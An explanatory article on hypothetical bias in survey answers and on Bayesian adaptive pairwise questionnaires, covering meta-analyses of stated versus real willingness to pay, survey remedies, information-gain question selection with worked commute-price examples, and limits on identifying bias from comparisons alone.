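# Correcting stated preferences toward real choices: Bayesian pairwise questions and latent-preference models

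## Why survey answers and choices differ

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose, with nothing depending on the answer. A revealed preference is what the person's actual choices indicate they want. Researchers mostly ask for stated preferences because they have no choices to observe. For example, nobody has bought a product that is still in development, and there is no market for a cleaner coastline. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, lawyers needed to put a monetary value on damage to Alaskan waters and wildlife. Surveys were one of the few ways to estimate it because the damage had no market price.

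The same person may answer the same survey question differently a week later. Survey answers also depart from behaviour in a consistent direction. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the systematic gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the outcome is real.

Two families of methods try to correct for these faults. In a Bayesian questionnaire, a person answers a series of pairwise comparisons, choosing the option they prefer from each pair, and researchers use the answers to estimate how much the person values each option. Researchers can also train a supervised model on cases where they have both hypothetical answers and real choices, then use it to predict real choices where they have only the answers. Companies that train AI systems on human feedback also fit a model to pairwise comparisons, so the same faults matter to them.

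### Noise, bias and the Bradley–Terry model

Both methods rest on latent utility, the unobserved value that a model assigns to an option for a person and infers from answers or choices. Call the latent utilities of two options $u_A$ and $u_B$. When someone compares the pair for the $k$-th time, a simple model of how strongly the answer leans toward A is

$$s_k = (u_A - u_B) + b + \varepsilon_k$$

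Here $b$ is systematic bias, error that pushes answers in a consistent direction, and $\varepsilon_k$ is response noise, random inconsistency that averages to zero. The average of $n$ answers is

$$\bar{s} = (u_A - u_B) + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\varepsilon_k$$

If the noise terms are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so collecting four times as many answers halves it. The bias does not shrink, because every answer contains the same $b$. Suppose someone prefers B by 1 unit and the survey setting adds 1.5 units in favour of A. With enough answers, the estimate approaches a 0.5-unit preference for A, which has the wrong sign despite its narrow error bars.

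Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends on what the researcher averages over. A bad mood that lasts an afternoon acts like bias within one session but like noise across a month of sessions.

Most surveys record which option a person picked but not how strongly they preferred it. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model that connects the two. In this model, the value a person attaches to an option varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average, and the person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. Economists call this random utility. It implies that people sometimes pick the option they like less on average, and that they do so more often when the two averages are close. The frequency of these reversals therefore indicates how far apart the averages are.

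Thurstone assumed that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, uses a logistic curve, which is nearly the same shape and easier to work with:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

When the utility gap between two options is 0, the person picks each half the time. They pick the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. The gap is measured relative to the noise in a person's answers, so someone who answers carelessly will seem to have weaker preferences than someone who answers carefully, even if both care equally about the options. Stated and revealed data routinely differ in scale for this reason. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, describe this difference as the one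 finding on which the fields they reviewed more or less agree. Analysts have to adjust for it before they compare utilities from the two sources.

In a hypothetical survey the exponent contains $u_A - u_B + b$, and the answers alone cannot separate the bias $b$ from the utility difference $u_A - u_B$. In an experiment reported in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Lee, 2023), participants could keep $5 they had earned or donate it to children with cancer. In the group that answered hypothetically, 61.3% said they would donate. In a separate group that decided about real money, 29.7% did. If we crudely treat each group as a single person, the Bradley–Terry formula gives donating a utility advantage of +0.46 in the hypothetical group and −0.86 in the real-money group. The difference, about 1.3, is the bias. Recruiting more hypothetical respondents would make the estimate of +0.46 more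 precise but would not bring it closer to −0.86.

This kind of bias affects some comparisons more than others. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment on beef steak by Lusk and Schroeder, in which hypothetical answers overstated how often people would buy, and therefore the total amount they would pay, but did not significantly distort how much more they would pay for one kind of steak than another. A study of salmon found the same. In terms of the equation, the reason may be that the hypothetical setting adds the same amount to every option that involves buying. If so, each steak gains against buying nothing, but the extra amount cancels when a person compares two steaks.

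The bias does not cancel when it affects one option more than the other. In another study reviewed by Haghani and colleagues, Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found significant bias when people valued a contribution to a wildlife campaign, but none when they valued a voucher for themselves. Their explanation is that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and a hypothetical donation lets them do so without spending money. A question that compares an ethical product with an ordinary one could therefore carry the full bias, even though both options are purchases.

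### How large hypothetical bias is

Most of the evidence concerns willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for something. Researchers divide the amount people state by the amount they actually pay, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Several meta-analyses have pooled these ratios, including a widely cited one by List and Gallet (2001). Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, later applied stricter rules for including studies. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, screened more than 500 articles, and Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, excluded public goods. The 2018 abstract does not give an average ratio, so the figure below is one Hu gave to Quality Assurance Magazine, a trade publication.

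| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Stated value divided by real value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies, 58 observations, both amounts people would pay and amounts they would accept | about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 observations, payments only, same question format for stated and real values | mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu (2018) | 131 studies, published and unpublished | about 2 |
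| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 effect sizes, consumer goods only | 1.21 |

These figures are closer than they look, because a few extreme cases pull up the mean in the data of Murphy and colleagues. The ratios there run from 0.76 to 25.08. In the working paper behind their article (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003), the ten highest ratios average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54. An overstatement of a third or a half is therefore a better guess for a typical study than the often-quoted factor of two or three.

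A few extreme observations can also produce a misleading result. List and Gallet had reported that bias is worse when people state what they would accept to give something up than when they state what they would pay. When Murphy and colleagues rechecked the data, the effect disappeared once they removed two ratios, 28.20 and 25.79. Both came from a single study that had used different methods to measure hypothetical and real values. In *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, Penn and Hu (2021) later collected 86 records from 21 studies of willingness to accept. Most showed no bias, or less than studies of payment usually do, and Penn and Hu's own field experiment with jars of honey found none.

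The amount at stake has a more consistent effect. Murphy and colleagues found that the ratio of stated to real value rises with the stated value, and Schmidt and Bijmolt found larger bias for more expensive products. This is plausibly because budgets constrain real purchases but not imaginary ones. How quickly the ratio rises is uncertain. Murphy and colleagues' simplest regression gives a ratio of 1.84 at a stated value of about $7 and 2.59 at about $27, but the same article also gives ratios of essentially 1 for $10 and 2 for $32.50. Part of the increase may also be an artefact, because a stated value that is high by chance also raises the ratio.

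The meta-analyses seem to conflict on which question format produces less bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias in indirect methods, where people choose among products and the analyst infers the price they would pay. These results conflict partly because the two studies classify questions differently. Of the 31 choice-based observations in Murphy and colleagues' data, 23 came from yes-or-no questions about a given price, and Schmidt and Bijmolt count such questions as direct. Some disagreement remains, because Penn and Hu (2018) found less bias in choice experiments, which are surveys where people choose repeatedly among options that differ in price and other features.

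Haghani and colleagues took another route and counted conclusions instead of averaging ratios, since choice experiments report too many different measures to pool. They found 57 articles that compared a hypothetical choice experiment with something more realistic. Slightly more than half reported clear bias, and the rest split between little bias and mixed results. The fields differ sharply:

- In health, seven of ten articles found little or no bias.
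- In consumer research, eleven of eighteen found strong evidence of it.
- In transport, twelve of fourteen found it, and often in the opposite direction from the usual one. In a laboratory study of unexpected waiting, the value people put on their time in hypothetical choices was 70% of the value they revealed when they really had to wait.

Haghani and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors take questions about health more seriously than shoppers take questions about products such as pasta. The design of the health studies may also matter, because all ten compared the hypothetical and real choices of the same people, who may have tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers. However, Schmidt and Bijmolt found larger bias in such designs for consumer goods. A small average gap also doesn't prove that hypothetical answers are safe to use for every purpose. *Identifying the impact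 of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) points out that average behaviour can be the same under real and hypothetical stakes even when the effect of an experimental treatment on that behaviour differs.

The figures above give little reason to expect that one correction factor will work in every setting. An expert panel of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration suggested dividing hypothetical values by two. For the typical study in Murphy and colleagues' data, that would turn a moderate overstatement into an understatement, and for waiting time it would make an existing understatement much worse. Harrison (2024), in *Real choices and hypothetical choices*, asks whether the bias transfers from one setting to another. If the correction has to vary with the setting, estimating it requires data from that setting.

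### Remedies in the question itself

Survey designers have tried to remove the bias before it enters the data. The most common method is a cheap talk script, a short text that tells respondents people tend to overstate what they would pay, explains why, and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. With a certainty follow-up, respondents rate how sure they are of each answer, and the analyst discounts the unsure ones, for instance by counting an unsure yes as a no. A consequentiality script stresses that the results may influence a real policy or a real payment. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they care about the outcome and believe that their answers might affect both the decision and what they pay.

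Truth-telling incentives reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so someone who holds a view will expect it to be more common than the average respondent does. The true answer therefore has the highest expected score, provided everyone else also answers truthfully.

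Penn and Hu (2018) found that cheap talk, certainty follow-ups and consequentiality all reduce the bias. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's account of the paper, cheap talk reduced it by 41%, consequentiality by 95% and certainty follow-ups by 99%. The two high figures are averages across studies that differ in much besides the remedy, and single experiments give less consistent results, so the problem should not be considered solved.

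Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, find strong evidence that asking respondents how sure they are can remove hypothetical bias completely, and that it can overcorrect. The analyst decides how sure a respondent must be for an answer to count, and a stricter cut-off gives a lower value. Without real choices to compare against, the analyst can't tell from the survey which cut-off is right. The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a review by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, includes a study in which recoding unsure answers the wrong way made the bias worse.

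Scripts that stress consequentiality have a similar difficulty. In a renewable energy study from the same review, people who believed more strongly that the survey would affect policy stated higher values, while people who believed more strongly that they would have to pay stated lower ones. A script that strengthens both beliefs could raise or lower the stated values.

The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare answers with and without a remedy. A working paper by Murphy and colleagues collected nine such studies. The ratio of stated to real value averaged 5.42 without a remedy (median 2.66) and 1.59 with one (median 1.18). In one donation experiment, by Lee, 61.3% of participants said they would donate, but 29.7% did when the money was real. The truth serum alone lowered the stated share to 45.3%. Cheap talk alone lowered it to 47.9%, closing about 42% of the gap, which is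 close to the average that Penn and Hu found. The two methods together gave 29.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the real choices.

Lee also checked whether the remedies correct the bias or merely lower the numbers. A remedy that corrects the bias should lower the numbers most for the apps where people exaggerate most. Across six social media apps, the correlation between the size of the reduction and the size of the bias was 0.36 for the combined method and −0.09 for cheap talk alone. This is the right test, but six apps are far too few to settle the question.

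Haghani and colleagues found 56 trials of ten kinds of remedy for survey bias, but nearly half had no real choices to compare with the answers. Researchers in those trials assumed that people overstate and counted any fall in the stated value as a success. When the value does not fall, such a trial cannot distinguish a useless remedy from a survey that had no bias to begin with. Penn and Hu (2019) found in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* that cheap talk works better when the real bias is larger, so some of its apparent failures may come from surveys with little bias to correct. A fall in the stated value can also mislead. In a study of cash payments to improve hygiene in Africa, giving people time to think lowered the payment they said they would accept. Actual take-up later showed that answers were already too low without the extra time, so the extra time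 made them less accurate.

Cerroni, Derbyshire and colleagues (2023), in *A Choice Matching Approach for Discrete Choice Analysis*, tested a refinement of the truth serum on choices among ready meals. The incentive made the estimates more reliable, meaning less variable, but left their validity, or truthfulness, unchanged. In the notation above, it seems to have reduced $\varepsilon$ without changing $b$. Their test had no real purchases either, so $b$ may have been small from the start.

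Haghani and colleagues conclude that no single remedy is enough and recommend using at least one in every choice experiment. A snack-choice experiment, grouped here with the trained models, tests several of these remedies against real choices.

### Two meanings of "true preference"

Every estimate of the bias depends on a ground truth, the measurement a study treats as correct when it scores a correction. Murphy and colleagues explicitly assume that cash payments are unbiased measures of what people would truly pay. These payments usually come from experiments. Haghani and colleagues counted 39 tests that used a choice experiment with some real consequence, such as one randomly drawn choice that the participant had to honour, and only seven that used the behaviour of people who did not know they were being observed.

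Lee found a case where the real choices needed correcting. Participants stated how much money they would need to give up Facebook for a week. The median was $4.94 when the question was hypothetical and $15.61 when it was real, so the hypothetical answers appeared to understate Facebook's value by two thirds. But the people with real money at stake also had to deactivate their accounts and let the researchers monitor them. Lee then asked two more groups the hypothetical question, with cheap talk and the truth serum. The group that heard nothing about monitoring gave a median of $11.58, and the group asked to imagine being monitored gave $15.00. Roughly $4 of the $15.61 was therefore probably compensation for being monitored, not for losing Facebook.

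The $15.61 figure is right for predicting how many people would join a monitored study at a given payment, but too high as a measure of what Facebook is worth to its users. "True preference" can mean either what a person would choose in a particular situation or what they would want with good information and time to reflect. A model trained on real choices is built to predict the first. It captures the second only if people's choices track what they would want on reflection, and there are serious doubts about that.

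The donation experiment also doesn't show what participants would endorse after thinking it over. A charity that wants to forecast its income should use the 29.7% who gave, not the 61.3% who said they would. But the hypothetical answers weren't necessarily wrong about people's values. Some participants may have flattered themselves, while others may have meant what they said and then found the $5 harder to give up than they expected.

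## How a Bayesian pairwise questionnaire works

A Bayesian pairwise questionnaire reduces the effect of noise in people's responses, but it does not correct systematic bias. It keeps a running estimate of each person's preferences and uses it to decide which pair of options to show next. Asking about every pair many times would also average out the noise, but 20 options make 190 pairs, and respondents lose patience long before getting through them once.

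### The procedure

The researcher starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the person's latent utilities before the first question. A researcher who knows little about the person can spread the probability evenly, as Wang, Liu and colleagues do in *Preference Construction* (2025), while one who has already surveyed similar people can base the prior on those people's answers. The prior matters most in the first few questions, after which the person's own answers outweigh it.

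The researcher also needs an answer model, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible utility. The Bradley–Terry model is a common choice. Ray's (2015) thesis on adaptive experiments describes three others that economists use to explain why people answer inconsistently. In the tremble model, people know what they want but occasionally pick the wrong option through inattention. In the Fechner model, they misjudge how much better one option is, which produces a pattern of mistakes like that of Bradley–Terry. In the random preference model, the preferences themselves shift from moment to moment.

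The model affects how much a surprising answer counts. Suppose someone picks a flat that seems far worse than the alternative. Under the tremble model, this could easily be a slip, since slips are equally likely on every question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a mistake that large is very unlikely, so the answer is strong evidence that the person likes something about the flat.

After each answer, Bayes' rule turns the old probabilities into new ones. Write $D$ for the answers so far, $q$ for the new question, $y$ for the answer to it and $u$ for a possible set of utilities:

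$$p(u \mid D, y) = \frac{P(y \mid q, u)\; p(u \mid D)}{\sum_{u'} P(y \mid q, u')\; p(u' \mid D)}$$

The update multiplies the probability of each $u$ by how likely that $u$ made the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior, which is the starting point for the next question. As long as the answer model allows for mistakes, no single answer can rule out a utility completely, so later answers can outweigh a wrong one.

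The questionnaire then picks another pair and repeats the update until it reaches a stopping rule. Many researchers fix the number of questions in advance, while others stop when the posterior is narrow enough for their purpose. Noise limits how strict that rule can be. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that with noisy tests, the chance of a wrong conclusion stays above zero even after every available test.

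### How the questionnaire picks the next pair

The usual criterion is information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the latent utility. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ of yes, it is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for an answer that is certain in advance.

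The direct way to find the best question is to work out the posterior that would follow each possible answer to each candidate question, and compare their entropies. That takes a great many updates. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use a rearrangement that gives the same number from the current posterior alone:

$$\text{IG}(q) = h\Big(\sum_u p(u \mid D)\,P(\text{yes} \mid q, u)\Big) \;-\; \sum_u p(u \mid D)\; h\big(P(\text{yes} \mid q, u)\big)$$

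This is the entropy of the average predicted answer minus the average entropy of the predicted answers. If everyone would say yes, the first term is close to zero, so the score is too. The score is also zero if the answer would be a coin toss whatever the person wants, because both terms equal 1 bit. A question scores well only when the predicted answer is nearly certain under each possible utility but differs between them.

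The subtraction is essential because, as Houlsby and colleagues describe, earlier methods that used only the uncertainty of the predicted answer kept selecting near ties and very noisy cases in classification problems.

Researchers who don't use a prior often rely on Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data can pin down a parameter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a study of choices made by AI models, gives the formula for logistic answers. Each question contributes the squared difference between the options, weighted by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option. That weight is 0.25 when the person is indifferent and about 0.05 when one option has a 95% chance of being chosen. A question about two very different options can therefore add little information, because the answer is easy to predict. Since $p$ depends on the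 preferences being measured, this approach needs pilot estimates, whereas information gain averages over the possible preferences.

### An example: what is a shorter commute worth?

Suppose a shorter commute is worth $2, $6 or $10 a day to a worker, and each value is equally likely at first. The questionnaire offers the shorter commute at an extra cost of $c$ dollars a day, and the worker chooses between that and the current commute. If the commute is worth $v$, the chance of a yes is

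$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(v-c)}}$$

A worker who values the commute at $4 more than it costs says yes 88% of the time.

| Cost per day | Yes if worth $2 | Yes if worth $6 | Yes if worth $10 | Average | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| $4 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| $6 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

At $6 the average prediction is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The three separate predictions have entropies of 0.53, 1 and 0.53, which average 0.68, so the gain is 0.32 bits. At $2 most workers would accept, and the one who might not is equally likely to accept or refuse. At $20 nearly everyone would refuse, and the gain drops to about 0.002 bits.

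If the worker accepts at $6, multiplying the prior of one third by 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 and rescaling gives probabilities of about 0.08 for $2, 0.33 for $6 and 0.59 for $10. The entropy falls from 1.585 bits to 1.270, and this drop of 0.315 bits equals the gain calculated from the formula.

The best whole-dollar question is now $7, which yields 0.21 bits. Asking about $6 again yields almost as much, 0.20 bits, because the earlier answer may have been wrong. If the worker also accepts at $7, the probabilities become 0.01, 0.21 and 0.78. If the worker refuses, they become 0.19, 0.53 and 0.28, and $6 becomes the most likely value.

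The 0.5 in the formula describes how consistently the worker answers. The example treats it as known, but in practice the questionnaire has to give it a prior and estimate it too.

The example also treats every difference in value as equally worth learning. An employer who plans to charge $4 a day for a shuttle bus only needs to know whether the commute is worth more than $4, not whether it is worth $6 or $10. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of the formula that ignores such distinctions, and with it the best whole-dollar question moves from $6 to $5. The change is small here, but it could be large with many parameters. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) object more generally that information gain can favour questions that reveal a lot about the model but little about the predictions anyone needs. They propose scoring questions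 by how much they improve those predictions.

### The main versions

The methods below all keep a set of possible utilities and narrow it with each answer. They differ in what they assume and in how they choose questions.

| Method | Form of utility | Noise in the answers | Aim of the next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | Any formula the researcher supplies | Part of that formula | Largest information gain |
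| BROAD | A list of complete theories | Some answers flipped | Separate the theories |
| Polyhedral, original | Sum of feature values | None | Halve the set of possible values |
| Polyhedral, probabilistic | Sum of feature values | Same error rate on every question | Same, averaged over which answers are right |
| Ellipsoidal | Sum of feature values | Logistic | Smallest expected region of uncertainty |
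| Gaussian process | Any function of the option's features, usually a smooth one | Normal | Largest information gain |
| Tree search | Sum of one score per criterion | Logistic | Largest reduction in uncertainty over several questions |

*Bayesian Adaptive Choice Experiments* (Drake, Payró and colleagues, 2022) describes **BACE**, the method closest to the commute example. The researcher supplies a model of choice, a prior over its parameters and a set of possible questions, and BACE chooses each question by information gain. With several parameters, the sums in the formula become too large to compute exactly, so BACE approximates them with random samples. The software runs these calculations on a server and can send the next question to survey platforms such as Qualtrics.

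Drake and colleagues give conditions under which the estimates converge on the true preferences, and show that they converge as fast as possible when people answer without noise. This is probably because the second term of the formula is then zero, so a question that splits the posterior in half yields a full bit. The $6 question in the example yields less than a third of a bit.

BACE can also estimate each person's preferences separately. The same researchers used it this way to measure what individual workers would pay for flexible hours or a flexible location. Separate estimates avoid a bias in pooled data. Careless answers make preferences look weaker, so a single model fitted to everyone's answers can get the average preference wrong.

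In *Modeling the Modeler*, Payró and Piermont (2024) ask what justifies ranking questions by information gain. They set out three principles: a question should be worth more than another if it always narrows down the person's utility further; its value should depend only on what the answers could reveal; and the value of learning something from one answer should not depend on what a different answer would have revealed. A researcher who accepts these principles must rank questions by the expected value of what they reveal. The principles don't determine how to measure that value. Reduction in entropy is one choice, and a researcher testing a specific hypothesis would use another. Payró and Piermont's model has no noise, so each answer rules out every utility that doesn't fit it.

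**Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)** is a method for testing which of several theories describes how a person chooses. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020) applies it to six theories of choice between gambles. They include expected value, under which people pick the gamble with the highest average payout, and versions of prospect theory, under which losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities. Each participant made only 30 choices. Imai and Camerer (2016) used adaptive questions to study how people weigh sooner rewards against later ones.

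The underlying algorithm comes from *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010). In the paper's simplest case, the respondent answers exactly one question wrong, and the researcher doesn't know which. For each theory, the algorithm makes one copy per question, with the predicted answer to that question flipped. A theory's copies form an equivalence class, and the researcher only needs to know which class is right, not which copy. If every pair of theories disagrees on at least three questions, the full set of answers always identifies the right theory.

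To choose questions, the algorithm draws a line between every two copies that belong to different theories. Each line's weight is the product of the two copies' probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it contradicts the copy at either end. The algorithm asks the question that is expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost, and stops when all surviving copies belong to one theory.

Golovin and colleagues show that simpler rules can do very badly. Suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses, with hypotheses 1 to 99 in one class and hypothesis 100 in another, and each question asks whether a particular hypothesis is true. Asking about hypothesis 100 reveals the class immediately. But a rule based on eliminating as many hypotheses as possible gives all 100 questions the same score, so it may need about 50 of them on average. Choosing questions by information gain about the class works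 here but fails in other cases, because two questions can each reveal nothing about the class alone but determine it together.

Edge cutting is guaranteed to have an expected cost at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times that of the best possible strategy, where $p_{\min}$ is the prior probability of the least likely copy. This guarantee is loose. With six equally likely theories, 30 possible questions and one flipped answer, $p_{\min}$ is 1/180 and the bound is about 11 times the best strategy's expected cost.

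**Polyhedral methods** come from conjoint analysis, a kind of market research that estimates how much each feature of a product matters to a buyer. They assume that a product's utility is the sum of its partworths, the values of its features. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) reviews the original version, in which the partworths cannot be negative and add up to 100. Every combination of partworths is a point in space, and the possible combinations fill a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. If a buyer prefers one wine to another, the features of the preferred wine must be worth more in total, which cuts off part of the polyhedron.

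The method picks a question that cuts the polyhedron roughly in half, so that someone whose partworths matched the current best estimate would be close to indifferent between the options. The cut goes across the longest axis because uncertainty is greatest along it. The estimate is a point near the middle of the remaining polyhedron.

This works well if people never make mistakes. But a single wrong answer discards the region that contains the true partworths, and no later answer can restore it. The estimate can then get no closer to them than the edge of the cut.

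Toubia and colleagues fix this by assuming that people choose the better option with a constant probability, such as 80%. After an answer to a pairwise question that splits the polyhedron in half, the method puts a weight of 0.6 on the half that fits the answer and 0.4 on the whole polyhedron, as if the question had never been asked. Half of the 0.4 also falls in the favoured half, which brings its total probability to 0.8. After ten questions there are up to 1,024 combinations of answers to trust or ignore, so the calculations soon become slow. A constant error rate is also crude, since people rarely choose a much worse product by mistake, so Toubia and colleagues tested their method on simulated answers with logistic noise.

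Sauré and Vielma, in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, also model a product's utility as the sum of its partworths, but they assume a normal prior and logistic noise, so the exact posterior is not normal. After each answer, they replace it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, which keeps the region of likely partworths an ellipsoid. An answer depends on the partworths only through the difference in utility between the two products, so the update needs an integral over just one variable, however many features the products have.

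The method chooses the pair of products that should leave the smallest D-error, a measure related to the volume of the ellipsoid. Sauré and Vielma prove that the expected D-error depends on only two properties of a pair, the expected gap in utility and the uncertainty about that gap. Earlier designers treated an even split and a cut across the longest axis as separate rules of thumb, often prioritizing one over the other. The proof gives the exact trade-off between them, so standard optimization software can find the best question without trying every pair. The number of questions is fixed in advance, and the basic version offers two products with no option to buy neither.

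**Gaussian processes.** How much someone likes a recipe or a picture is unlikely to be a sum of feature values, and no other formula is obvious. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so it can represent uncertainty about a utility function without fixing its form. The researcher chooses a kernel, which sets how closely the utilities of two options are related based on how similar the options are. If someone likes one curry, the kernel determines how much that raises the estimated utility of another.

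Houlsby and colleagues combine this with normal noise. For any pair, let $\mu$ be the expected utility gap and $\sigma^2$ its variance, in units where the noise in a comparison has variance 1. Their approximation to the information gain is

$$\text{IG} \approx h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right)$$

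where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $C = \sqrt{\pi \ln 2 / 2}$, about 1.04. Take pairs with $\mu = 0$, where the predicted answer is always fifty-fifty. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the two options are almost certainly about equally good, and the gain is less than 0.01 bits. If $\sigma$ is 3, one is probably much better but the model can't tell which, and the gain is 0.67 bits.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the model depends on how closely the kernel relates different options. If the kernel treats only near-identical options as related, each answer reveals almost nothing about the rest. If it relates them too closely, the model misses real differences in taste. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) also presents alternatives to normal noise, including a model in which people cannot tell apart options whose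 utilities are very close.

Every method described so far assumes that a person's answers come from a single utility function, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, apart from noise. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe models that drop this assumption and learn directly which of two options a person would pick, but these models generally need much more data.

### Planning several questions ahead

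Most of these methods are greedy, meaning they pick the question that looks best on its own. Sauré and Vielma's "one-step look-ahead" rule is also greedy, because it considers only the effect of the next answer. Greedy rules are often close to optimal, except when questions are useful mainly in combination.

Planning ahead is hard because there are so many possible sequences of questions and answers. With 20 options, each round has 190 possible pairs and two possible answers, so five rounds allow about 8 trillion sequences. Wang and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from board-game programs, to try to reduce the variance of the estimated utilities as much as possible over the whole interview. It simulates sequences of questions and answers, concentrating on the most promising ones. Each simulated answer requires a new posterior, so they use a fast approximation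 that takes under a second. They model answers with Bradley–Terry and treat utility as a sum of scores on separate criteria.

*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) also treats the whole questionnaire as one problem with a fixed number of questions. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) does the heavy computation before the interview by training a neural network to choose questions, which leaves little to compute while the respondent waits. *BED-LLM*, by Choudhury and colleagues, chooses questions by information gain but uses a language model's predictions as the answer model, so the questions can be in ordinary language.

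### When earlier answers determine later questions

Adaptive questions can mislead anyone who analyses the answers as if the questions had been chosen at random. In the commute example, 58% of all workers would accept at a cost of $5 and 42% at $7. But workers who accept at $6 are next asked about $7, and those who refuse are asked about $5. In this second round, 61% of those asked about $7 will accept, against 39% of those asked about $5, because the workers who value the commute most face the higher price. Without accounting for this, an analyst could conclude that people prefer to pay more.

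Economists call this problem endogeneity. The analyst treats the price as an outside cause, but it depends on the worker's unobserved tastes. Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters in adaptive surveys. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies that found serious bias and others that found none. One study found bias when fitting a single model to several respondents but not when analysing each respondent separately.

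Danaf and colleagues show that the estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the truth as data accumulate, if two conditions hold. The analysis must include every answer, and the opening question must not depend on the person's tastes. The reason is visible in the probability of the whole interview:

$$P(y_1 \mid q_1, u)\;\, P(q_2 \mid q_1, y_1)\;\, P(y_2 \mid q_2, u)\; \cdots$$

The term for choosing $q_2$ depends on the recorded first question and answer, not on the utilities $u$. Because it is the same for every $u$, it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities, and the posterior is the same as if the researcher had planned those questions from the start. If someone discards the first answer, the choice of $q_2$ becomes evidence about $u$ that the analysis ignores, which is what went wrong with the second round above. The same problem occurs when the opening price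 is based on an earlier survey that the analysis leaves out. In simulations by Danaf and colleagues, the bias from a poor starting point shrank as each person made more choices.

The cancellation also requires a correct answer model. If seeing $6 first makes $7 look expensive, the second answer depends on the first question as well as on the worker's preferences, and the formula above has no term for that.

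Adaptive questions could also tempt people to answer strategically. In experiments with real payments, someone might choose a worse gamble now to see better ones later. Ray argues that this is unlikely, because participants don't know how the method picks questions, could not do the calculations if they did, and would gain very little even from perfect play. The experimental choices also showed no sign of strategic answering.

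## What comparisons alone can and cannot identify

Suppose a worker in the commute example really values the shorter commute at $2 a day, but answers every hypothetical question as if it were worth $4 more. This worker gives the same answers as someone who values it at $6. With $v$ for the real value, $b$ for the bias and $c$ for the daily cost, the chance of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(v+b-c)}}$$

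The probability depends only on the sum of the value and the bias, so a worker with $v=2$ and $b=4$ has the same probability at every price as a worker with $v=6$ and $b=0$, and no choice of prices can distinguish them.

Suppose the questionnaire asks about $6 twenty times and the worker accepts ten times. If the researcher began with equal probabilities for $2, $6 and $10, the posterior probability is now more than 99.9% for $6 and about 0.02% for $2, the true value. Repeating the question has averaged out the noise but left the researcher nearly certain of the wrong value.

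This is a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the quantity sought. Asking more questions solves a shortage of data, but not this problem.

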